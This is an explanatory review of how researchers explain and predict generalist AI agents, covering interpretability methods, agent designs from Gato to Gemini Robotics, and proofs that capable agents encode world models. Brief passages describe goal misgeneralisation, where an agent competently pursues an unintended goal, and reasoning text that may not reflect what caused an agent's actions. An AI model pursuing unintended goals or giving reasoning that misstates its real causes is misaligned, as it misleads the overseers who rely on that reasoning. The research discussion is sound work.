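# Explaining and Predicting the Behaviour of Generalist AI Agents

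## What generalist agents are, and what it means to explain or predict one

A generalist agent is a single trained neural network that chooses actions in many different domains. The same network might answer questions, describe a photograph, play a video game and steer a robot arm, all with one set of stored numbers called weights. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two well-known cases: Gato (2022), which covers Atari games, robotics and language, and SIMA 2 (2025), which follows instructions across a collection of video games.

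People build generalist agents to work in situations where nobody has tested them. An observer can try to predict what an agent will do there by tracing the network's computation, by attributing beliefs and goals to the agent, or by counting how often similar agents have acted in a given way. How well each method works depends on whether something about the agent stays the same when its surroundings change.

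An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations, together with any instruction, into an action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π_θ(a | s) = P(A_t = a | S_t = s), the probability that an agent with weights θ takes action a at time t when the world is in state s. An agent that sees only part of the world has to use its observations so far instead of s. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but a generalist agent's policy comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples or practice runs. The training distribution consists of the situations in those examples or runs and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the agent now meets.

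Suppose developers train a household robot in a hundred flats where the cups stand on open shelves. The robot faces a distribution shift when its owner asks for a cup in a house where the cups are in a closed cupboard.

### One algorithm, or one set of weights

Luo and colleagues distinguish two achievements that are both called "general". DreamerV3, a learning algorithm, handles more than 150 tasks with one training configuration, but it produces a separate policy for each task. Nothing that the network for one task learns is passed to the network for another, so it makes no sense to ask whether a goal carries over between them.

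The question does make sense for a generalist agent, which keeps the same weights from domain to domain, but shared weights don't settle it. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer is a single network trained on 41 Atari games. It was tested on five others only after further training on those five, which changed its weights. Luo and colleagues describe a comparison of 120 training configurations in which skill with the interface carried over widely, while later gains were limited to the worlds used in training and others closely related to them.

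### Three explanations of one fetched cup

The robot rolls into the kitchen, opens the cupboard and comes back with a cup. Why did it do that?

A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produced the movement. The camera image enters the network as numbers, each layer turns one long list of numbers (its activations) into the next, and the last list sets the motors. Researchers can observe every step of this process. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can inspect a language model's weights and activations and alter them precisely, which they can't do with people. But researchers have no blueprint for the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

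In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described a way round this kind of difficulty. One can predict an object's behaviour from its physical make-up (the physical stance), or ignore the physics and assume that the object will do what its makers designed it to do, as everyone does with an alarm clock (the design stance). The design stance is of little use for a trained network, because the developers designed the training and not the policy. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

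Applied to the robot, this gives predictions with little calculation. If the robot watched somebody move the cup to the dishwasher, it will go there, but if it was out of the room at the time, it will go to the cupboard first. Dennett gives the example of a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner learns that her caller is on the way home, with the boss coming to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would reach the same answer, but only by tracking every near-collision on the road.

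Dennett argues that this does not make everything a believer. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but attributing that belief and desire to it adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew it would stay put. Attributing beliefs has to improve predictions, and whether it does is an objective matter, even though people are free to choose whether to try it.

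The thermostat is a harder case, because saying that it "wants" 68 degrees does predict something. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects that the explanation doesn't need a goal, because one mechanism accounts for all of the behaviour: the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. But an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and according to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, no single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour. The same test can be applied to the robot. If every fetch comes from one routine that drives to a fixed shelf and closes the gripper, goals add nothing to the explanation. If the robot opens cupboards, moves chairs and asks where the cup has gone, "it is trying to get the cup" identifies what these actions have in common, which a description of motors and circuits would miss.

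Dennett treats this as a matter of degree. The more a thermostat can sense and do, the fewer interpretations of its internal states will fit. If he is right, this approach suits generalist agents better than agents that play a single game, because each additional domain is another chance to expose a wrong attribution. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) likewise call beliefs, intentions and goals the most natural abstractions for predicting agents, though they prove limits on what behaviour alone can support.

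A statistical explanation places the fetch among many recorded attempts, without any claim about the agent's internal workings or aims. For example, robots of this kind might bring the right cup nine times in ten in rooms this cluttered and dim. In a post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with more or fewer bends and on days with more or less fog. From the results, researchers can infer one level of ability for bends and another for fog, and use both to predict the car's performance in a new combination. The method yields probabilities, which the intentional stance usually doesn't. But someone has to decide which recorded cases are similar, and that judgement becomes doubtful in an unfamiliar setting.

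A single success doesn't show which explanation of a behaviour is right. Voudouris retells a story from the Victorian naturalist George Romanes about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch. If the cat understood the mechanism, she should be able to open a slightly different door. If she was copying people, she would need to see someone open the new door first. If she had learned by trial and error, she would probably fail with any new design, and if she had associated the trick with the door's colour, she might fail once the door was repainted. All four explanations fit what Romanes reported, so telling them apart requires testing the cat on a different door.

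### What would count as a stable belief or goal

A belief-like structure is an internal state that tracks a fact about the world and guides action accordingly. For the robot's state to count as a stable belief that the cup is in the cupboard, it should persist when the cupboard is out of camera view. It should also hold across contexts, so that the robot uses the same state whether its owner asks for the cup or asks where it is. Finally, altering the state should change behaviour in the expected way. If researchers replace it with the state that represents the cup being in the dishwasher, the robot should go to the dishwasher rather than just stall.

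Claims about an agent's goals need similar tests. A goal-like structure steers the agent towards one kind of outcome across situations. If the robot has such a structure, it should resume the errand after an interruption and find another route when a chair blocks the first. If researchers alter the structure, the robot should pursue a different outcome with the same skills.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for counting a language model's internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate on subjects where the model has had ample opportunity to learn the truth, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Coherence can be hard to satisfy. In earlier work, they tested a method that identified true statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy,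 but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added sentences containing "not".

They leave stability over time open, but a robot needs some stability because fetching a cup takes many steps. It has to keep track of the cup's present location only during the errand, perhaps in activations or recorded observations. A lasting tendency to fetch cups has to persist between errands, and in an agent with no memory from one errand to the next, only the weights can store it.

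*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a purely behavioural criterion, under which a model believes something if it consistently answers that way when asked. Such a description may predict behaviour well even if its parts don't match parts of the network. The claim that the network contains a matching structure is stronger and needs its own evidence.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even careful measurement can identify a goal objectively. In their example, a mouse running through a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour fits all three descriptions, and anyone probing its internals must first specify which goal to look for. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

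The argument undermines the idea that an agent has a single goal to be discovered, but it does less to undermine claims that one description of the goal is better than another. "Fetches cups" and "fetches anything with a handle" predict the same behaviour until somebody puts a jug on the shelf, and then one of them predicts better. Dennett allows that two interpretations may sometimes tie, and he counts the tie as another objective fact. For prediction, the dangerous ties are between interpretations that agree throughout testing but diverge in deployment.

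### Grades of unfamiliarity

"Unfamiliar" can mean anything from a cup at the wrong end of the shelf to a different world.

| What is new | Example for the robot | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The cup stands at the other end of a known shelf | The policy does more than replay fixed movements |
| Task | "Bring the plate", in a kitchen from training | Known skills work under a new instruction |
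| Map | A kitchen with a new layout | Search and navigation do not depend on one floor plan |
| Rules | Cupboards open only after someone presses a switch | The agent adjusts when actions have new consequences |
| Whole environment | A workshop with other tools and other controls | Several abilities hold up together |

Luo and colleagues warn against treating such distinctions as a ranking of difficulty. A new mode of a familiar game can change the rules substantially, while two games with different titles may share controls and objectives. In Atari experiments, policies failed after fairly small changes of mode. The help an agent gets also matters, because acting immediately, acting after seeing demonstrations and acting after further training are three different tests.

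A held-out environment (a whole game, world or scene kept out of training) can also be less new than it looks. Luo and colleagues describe a test in which researchers consistently renamed every term in the card game *Slay the Spire*. The test showed that part of the language models' performance had depended on prior knowledge of the game.

### Two ways to fail

In a strange kitchen the robot may simply lose competence. It misjudges the cupboard door, drops the cup or stops in the hallway.

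The robot may also remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose every cup in training was blue, but here the cup is white and stands beside a blue jug. The robot finds the kitchen, opens the cupboard, grasps the jug and delivers it. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. Experimenters have produced it deliberately. It is harder to predict than a loss of competence because "bring the cup" and "bring the blue thing" led to identical behaviour in the training flats.

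Ability and goals are easy to confuse from outside, and Arghal and colleagues note that an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability and not the goal. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved through text-based mazes towards a marked square. They trained classifiers on the model's activations to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that these errors came more from an inaccurate representation of the maze than from the lack of a goal. In another maze they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still reached its target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

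### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation injection

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen fact from a network's activations. For the robot, researchers would record the activations h in many runs, label each run "cup in cupboard" or "cup elsewhere", and fit a list of numbers w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for one label and low for the other. They would then test the probe on new runs. None of this changes the robot's network.

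A successful probe shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it, since the information may be a by-product that no later step depends on. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on a synthetic task in which one property of the input was random noise, irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe recovered that property well above chance. A failed probe can also mislead, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover well, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, linear probes identified 39.1% of cells on 11-by-11 grids, while a small non-linear classifier identified 75.7%.

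Researchers must decide in advance what a probe will look for, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. A sparse autoencoder relaxes this requirement. It is a second network that represents activations using only a few features at a time, so that h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly it is active. The network is trained to reconstruct h closely while keeping most f_i at zero. People then examine which inputs activate each feature and give it a label, such as "handle" or "cupboard door". These labels are interpretations, and the reconstruction always loses some of the information in h.

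*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe that tracked truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer factual questions wrongly. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features from that overlap flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. This is one probe on one model, but the gap is wide, and the probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

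Activation injection, often called activation patching, directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the robot once with the cup in the dishwasher and save the activations. They run it again with the cup in the cupboard and, partway through the computation, overwrite some activations with the saved ones. If the robot now heads for the dishwasher, the saved activations carried information that its behaviour depends on. The results can differ sharply from what probes suggest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models trained to count objects, a probe recovered the count from one position in the middle layers with about 90% accuracy, yet swapping the activations there left the model's answer unchanged. Other activations in the middle layers influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from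 them.

A null result is harder to interpret. When Arghal and colleagues overwrote single layers at the positions where their classifiers had found the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they overwrote all layers at once, and only at the maze text or just before the model's answer. The map may be spread so widely that editing one copy has no effect, or the model may not use the copy that the classifiers found.

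## How generalist agents are built

Every generalist agent has activations that researchers can probe or overwrite. Some agents also produce written reasoning, instructions passed from a planning model, or forecasts from a simulator, which people can read without special tools. An agent's design determines which of these it produces, and its training affects how far an observer can rely on them.

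### Gato: everything becomes a token

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a network of about 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks. Gato is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows in a simple form how one network can act in many domains. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which takes a sequence of tokens (numbered units) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Reed and colleagues therefore had to convert the data from every task into tokens.

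A standard program splits text into word fragments and gives each fragment one of 32,000 numbers. Images enter as patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. Button presses are already recorded as whole numbers. Joint readings and motor commands vary continuously, so Reed and colleagues scaled them to between −1 and 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins. They then added 32,000 to each bin number to keep these numbers distinct from those used for text. Each time step consists of the observation, a separator and then the action.

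In one of the tasks, a robot arm has to stack a red block on a blue one. Twenty times a second, two cameras each supply a 128-by-128-pixel image, which is divided into 64 patches, and sensors supply the arm's joint angles. The software adds all of this to the sequence, followed by the separator. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one. If it draws 32,640, subtracting 32,000 gives bin 640, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1. This is the first of the arm's four speeds. The software adds the token to the sequence and draws the next, continuing until it has all four speeds and a command for the gripper. The arm then moves, new images arrive and the cycle repeats.

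Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. For a sequence of tokens s_1 to s_L, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_l m_l log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1}),

where m_l is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings. Gato therefore learned to predict what comes next in a text and what an expert would do next, but nothing in its training directly rewarded it for predicting what it would see next.

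Most of the experts were themselves neural networks. A specialist agent had learned each simulated control task by trial and error, and Gato learned to copy its recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. Reed and colleagues got good results by keeping only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert level.

Many tasks share the same body and the same kind of observation, so the network needs a way to distinguish them. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task. Half of those extracts came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is often visible. When using the trained network, operators first give it a recording of somebody or something doing the task successfully. This prompt identifies the task, as an instruction does in later agents.

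Gato's context, the stretch of sequence it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens. At the camera size above, that covers seven or eight steps of block stacking, or less than half a second. Reed and colleagues added a mechanism at deployment that carries some information forward from earlier steps, but Gato still has little capacity to keep a belief about a block that has gone out of view. An observer of the arm can read the prompt and the probabilities of the next action, but Gato writes no reasoning, so the observer has to get anything else from the activations.

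Sourbut doubts that sharing weights across tasks achieved much. In *Gato's Generalisation*, a post in which he deliberately plays devil's advocate, he argues that Gato is no more general than the collection of experts it copied. He guesses that each domain leaves an easily detected signature in the token stream, and that the network learned to recognise the signature and switch to a skill it had stored more or less separately. Gato had ample capacity to store skills this way, with about a thousand times as many weights as DQN, an earlier network that learned one Atari game at a time. Sourbut also points out that, with further training, Gato learned new tasks quickly when it had already learned closely related ones, but that its earlier training hindered it on the one Atari game Reed and colleagues had kept out of the original training.

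Four held-out tasks, only one of them an Atari game, are weak evidence for either side, and Sourbut labels the switching explanation as speculation. He proposes testing it by checking how early in the network a simple classifier can identify the current task. The result would matter for prediction because, if Gato is a bundle of specialists, its behaviour in one domain is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and its behaviour in an unfamiliar setting depends on which specialist that setting triggers.

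### SIMA 2 and Game-TARS: reasoning in words

Gato learned language and control together from scratch. More recent designs usually begin with a network that can already handle language and images. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), for example, started from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. The agent receives a game as video frames, without access to the game's internal data, and outputs text in a fixed format. Ordinary software converts this text into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. The text can also include remarks to the user and internal reasoning, which stay in the agent's history and can influence its later behaviour.

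Most of the SIMA Team's training data came from people playing video games with a keyboard and mouse. In some sessions, one person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In others, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out. The team preferred the second method for linking words to actions, because a description added later may not match what the player was trying to do. They mixed the recordings with ordinary Gemini training data, which they found crucial for preserving the model's existing abilities.

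Recorded play contains no reasoning, so the SIMA Team picked a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write thoughts and dialogue that fitted both the scene and the player's next actions. They call the result bridge data because it links high-level talk to key presses. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Each practice task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success.

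The written reasoning can help an observer predict what the agent will do. When a user asks SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it first writes that its target is the red house down the street, and then walks there.

But SIMA 2's reasoning may not describe what caused its actions. Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the bridge data after it had been given the successful actions, so SIMA 2 learned to produce reasoning that looks right alongside a good action. SIMA 2 was later rewarded for completing tasks, answering questions correctly and following instructions, but none of these rewards depended on whether its reasoning was accurate. One could test whether the reasoning affects the actions by changing "red house" to "blue house" in the reasoning and watching where the agent goes.

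ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Game-TARS*, rejected reasoning written after the event, arguing that reconstructing a player's real-time thoughts is nearly impossible. Instead, their players spoke their thoughts aloud during the game, at least three times a minute. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, a language model cleaned it up, and software moved each thought next to the later action that it matched best. Even after this editing, the result is probably closer to the players' actual reasons than bridge data is. However, a network that learns to produce similar sentences may have other causes for its key presses.

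Game-TARS acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds but reasons only at some steps, so an observer sees long runs of actions with an occasional sentence of reasoning. Its actions are mouse movements, clicks and key presses, which work in almost any computer program. ByteDance Seed trained the model on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of gameplay.

ByteDance Seed also ran into two ways in which behaviour cloning can teach the wrong rule. First, more than 90% of the actions in their recordings repeated the previous one, as when a player holds down the key for walking forward, so a network could imitate the data quite well by repeating itself. They therefore gave the k-th identical action in a row a weight of (1/2)^(k−1) in the loss, so that the tenth counts 1/512 as much as the first. Second, the recordings had a small delay. If an action is logged slightly late, the screen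 already shows its effect, and the network can learn to infer the action from the effect. It would then do well on the recordings but badly in live play, where the effect has not happened yet. They corrected the delay by matching the logged mouse movements to the cursor's position in the video.

### NitroGen: one picture in, sixteen actions out

A generalist game player needs neither language nor reasoning. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained the network *NitroGen* purely by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. Gameplay videos usually don't record which buttons the player pressed, but some players display a small picture of their gamepad that lights up as they use it. Magne and colleagues trained a second network to read these displays, and in their tests it identified button states correctly in 96% of frames. They then covered up the gamepad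 in the training videos so that NitroGen couldn't copy the button presses from the display.

NitroGen takes in a single frame and outputs the next 16 actions, each with 16 button states and 4 joystick values. It produces them by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a plausible action a little at a time. In training, the algorithm takes a recorded block of actions A and a block of random noise ε, and mixes them:

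x_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network takes the frame, the mixture and the value of τ as input and learns to predict the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise towards the recorded actions. When the agent plays, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps (16 in NitroGen) to reach the block of actions it carries out.

Flow matching is more complicated than predicting the numbers directly, but it handles situations with several good answers better. If half the players in the recordings dodged a boulder to the left and half to the right, an agent trained to output the average would run straight into it. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to a left dodge and other noise to a right dodge. The same picture can therefore lead to different behaviour, and even an observer who knows every weight may have to predict a set of probabilities.

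Magne and colleagues found no benefit from showing the network more than one past frame. They suggest that the opening scene of an action game already makes clear what to do. NitroGen receives no instructions, and it has no information about anything that happened before the current frame unless traces are still on screen. It cannot keep track of an enemy that has walked out of view. If a belief should persist when its object is hidden, NitroGen cannot have beliefs about particular hidden things, whatever general knowledge of games its weights contain. An observer also has no words or forecasts to read, only activations.

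### Robots with a separate action generator

Robot motors need smooth and frequent commands, but language models produce one token at a time. Many robot designers use a vision-language-action model, which is a pretrained vision and language network that developers train further to output actions. In *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) distinguish between models that do everything in one network, models with a separate action generator, and hierarchies in which one level sets tasks for another.

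Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, released in 2025, has a detached generator and also divides the work into levels. Black, Brown, Darpinian and colleagues (*π0.5*) trained it on data from several kinds of robot, web data, labelled objects and examples of breaking a job into subtasks. According to the reading notes *π0.5 + Knowledge Insulation*, the vision-language network first learns actions as tokens, much as Gato did, and the developers then attach an "action expert" that uses flow matching.

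In a bedroom, the model might first write the subtask "Pick up pillow". The action expert then uses the camera images and the subtask to generate 50 motor commands, enough for one second of movement, according to the summary *Pi0.5 (pi-zero-point-five)*. Information passes from the vision-language network to the action expert and not back, as Deep Paper explains. A probe on the vision-language network therefore can't detect what the action expert computes, so researchers have to examine both to explain the model's behaviour fully.

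The written subtask is easier to use than either, because an observer can read in it what the robot should attempt over the next few seconds. However, the public version of the model, Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, includes only the flow-matching part, because Physical Intelligence did not release the component that predicts subtasks. Outside researchers therefore get the weights and activations but not the written subtasks, the most readable part of the original system. Physical Intelligence has since used reinforcement learning to improve a successor, π*0.6, so its later policies no longer just copy demonstrations.

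Google DeepMind makes the division sharper by using two models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of a request to pack a suitcase for London. A planning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses which clothes to take and sends the action model instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". Before it outputs any movement, the action model can break an instruction into smaller written steps, as small as "move the gripper to the left". The team found that this written thinking improved progress on long tasks, and suggests that people can use it to predict the robot's next steps.

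An instruction from the planner is in one way better evidence than SIMA 2's reasoning, because it is an input to a different network, the action model, which gets information about the job only from such instructions and what it observes. If someone wants sandals but the planner asks for the rain jacket, the action model has no other way to find out about the sandals. The action model may still misread the instruction or fail to carry it out. The instruction also doesn't show why the planner chose the jacket. An observer would need the planner's reasoning or activations to find that out.

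Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, keeps this arrangement. One model plans from instructions and camera video, and another generates the movement commands (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*). On Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the system sorted parts into trays with a 96% success rate. The new version also reviews the robot's reasoning during the task to avoid hazards (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). In DeepMind's tests, safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. If the review produced those gains, the reasoning must contain some information about what the robot will do next. Few outsiders can test this yet, because only DeepMind's robotics partners have access to the model.

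### Acting directly or consulting a simulator

A robot can pack a suitcase using a plan in words that doesn't include a prediction of what each movement will do to the clothes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes choosing an action from predicting its consequences. Let h_t be everything the agent has observed and done up to time t, and let g be its task. The policy, π(a_t | h_t, g), gives the probability that the agent takes action a_t. A forward model, p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), gives the probability of each possible next observation if the agent takes that action. An agent with a forward model that it can run separately has an explicit world model.

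Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from behind a jug. A policy trained by behaviour cloning outputs whatever movement people tended to make in similar scenes. An agent that plans with a learned simulator, or forward model, uses it to predict the outcomes of several sequences of movements. It predicts that reaching straight ahead would knock the jug over, but that moving the jug aside would bring the cup within reach. The agent scores these outcomes, carries out the first movement of the best sequence, looks again and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this procedure model predictive control.

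This design is the most informative for an observer, who can see what the agent's model predicts and compare it with what happens. The scoring rule shows what the agent is selecting for, and sometimes the developers have written that rule themselves. A strange action then has at least two possible explanations, a bad forecast or a bad score, and people can check each separately. In a cloned policy, forecasting and scoring are mixed together in one set of weights.

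The advantage shrinks when the forecasts are hard to read. Some world models predict future images, but others predict only a compressed internal description of the future, which is another list of numbers that researchers must decode. Accurate simulation is also difficult. Zhu singles out physical contact and human behaviour as hard to simulate well, and a household robot has to deal with both.

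Direct policies do not need a simulator, but Zhu describes other weaknesses. A cloned policy learns from situations its demonstrators encountered, but in use it faces situations its own actions produced. A small error can lead it into a situation the demonstrators never encountered, where its next error is likely to be larger. Cloning alone also gives it no way to improve on the people or programs it copies, which is one reason SIMA 2 and π*0.6 include a stage of reinforcement learning.

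A simulator can help train an agent without being part of it. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, generated thousands of simulated trials from a recorded scene to speed up the training of Gemini Robotics 2.5. The SIMA Team similarly had SIMA 2 practise in interactive worlds generated by the model Genie 3. This practice shapes the policy's weights, but it doesn't give an observer a forecast of the finished agent's next action.

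Recent "world-action models" combine the two approaches by learning actions and future observations together. The rules of probability allow two ways of dividing up the combined prediction:

p(a_t, o_{t+1} | h_t, g) = π(a_t | h_t, g) · p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, g)
p(a_t, o_{t+1} | h_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} | h_t, g) · p(a_t | h_t, o_{t+1}, g)

The two lines are mathematically equal, but they describe agents that work differently. An agent built on the first line picks an action and then predicts the result, so its prediction may have no influence on that action. An agent built on the second line predicts a future and then works out which action leads there. Because the prediction helps cause the action, editing the prediction should change the action.

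A policy with no separate forward model may still have an implicit world model, meaning that its weights contain predictive information it uses to choose actions. Zhu thinks acting well often requires this. Gato was not trained to predict images, but stacking blocks depends on how blocks move when an arm pushes them, so the network may have had to learn something about that to copy the experts. We cannot tell from the design and the loss alone whether it did.

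## Proofs that a generally capable agent must encode a model of its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices can be used to estimate the probabilities of what each action leads to. In the proof, these estimates are the agent's implicit world model. The proof depends on the agent's success, not its architecture or training, so it applies to a cloned policy as much as to an agent with a simulator.

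### States, goals and failure rates

The environment in the proof is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and actions. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, there is a fixed probability P_ss′(a), or P for short, that taking a in s leads to s′, regardless of how the agent arrived in s. For example, if a stiff cupboard door opens four times in five when a household robot pulls its handle, then P = 0.8 for the transition from "closed" to "open" under the action "pull". A table of all these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment.

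Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the whole state, never randomises, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails in a real kitchen, where a smashed cup cannot be made whole again.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs on a broken machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

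The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy finishes a job 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must finish it at least 54% of the time. This condition applies only to the agent's results, not to its beliefs or rationality.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

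The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To extract the estimate for the stiff door, an observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. It must immediately turn left and then have the door open on at most k of its next 25 pulls, or immediately turn right and then have the door open on more than k of them. Between pulls it closes the door and returns to its place. The robot can't influence how many pulls succeed, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the likelier option at the start. Its first turn therefore indicates which option it treats as likelier.

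The observer repeats the request with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At first the robot turns right, because a door that opens four times in five will almost certainly open more than once or twice in 25 pulls. A perfect robot still turns right at k = 19, since the chance of more than 19 openings is 62%. At k = 20 it turns left, because the chance of at most 20 openings is 58%. The observer divides the switching point by the number of pulls and gets 20/25 = 0.8. The observer needs only the robot's first move, so the robot never has to touch the handle. The observer fills in the whole table by doing the same for every other transition.

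A less capable robot may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With δ = 0.4, it may turn left at k = 19, where the worse bet has a 38% chance of success, which is 62% of the best chance. At k = 18, the worse bet has only 28% of the best chance, which is too low. So the robot switches at 19, 20 or 21, and the estimate is 0.76, 0.80 or 0.84.

The bound comes from the spread in the number of openings. Over 25 pulls, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 2. A perfect agent switches at the median, which is never more than one standard deviation from the average, so the error can't exceed 2/25, or 0.08. A failure rate of δ multiplies this bound by 1/√(1 − δ). Each pull has two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pulling and one for the result. The first turn adds another, so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51.

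| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 793 | 0 | 0.005 |

Deeper goals can make up for a lower success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals as much about its environment as a perfect agent does, if it maintains that rate on goals about ten times as deep.

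The bound is less informative for rare events. When P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so even an estimate of zero would fall within it. Suppose that one pull in a hundred takes the door off its hinges. The theorem does not guarantee that a robot that is perfect at goals of this depth has learned that this can happen. The bound falls to half the event's probability only at a depth of about 800. This seriously limits the theorem's use for predicting accidents, most of which are rare.

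### Why the goals must be long and varied

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the very next step. Even if the agent is optimal, no procedure can extract any information about the transition probabilities from its policy. The agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. A robot whose goal is to have the door open at the next step pulls the handle whether pulling works 80% of the time or 8%, provided nothing else works better. The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

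The variety of an agent's goals matters as well as their length. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the optimal policy for a single reward contains only N log M bits of information about an environment with N states and M actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while the table of transition probabilities has 1,900 independent entries. Each new goal in the extraction procedure adds information about the environment, so an agent that plays one game perfectly for one kind of score provides far less of it.

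### Recovery in a small test world

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For goals of depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

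The agents failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so they did not meet the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked, and its mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

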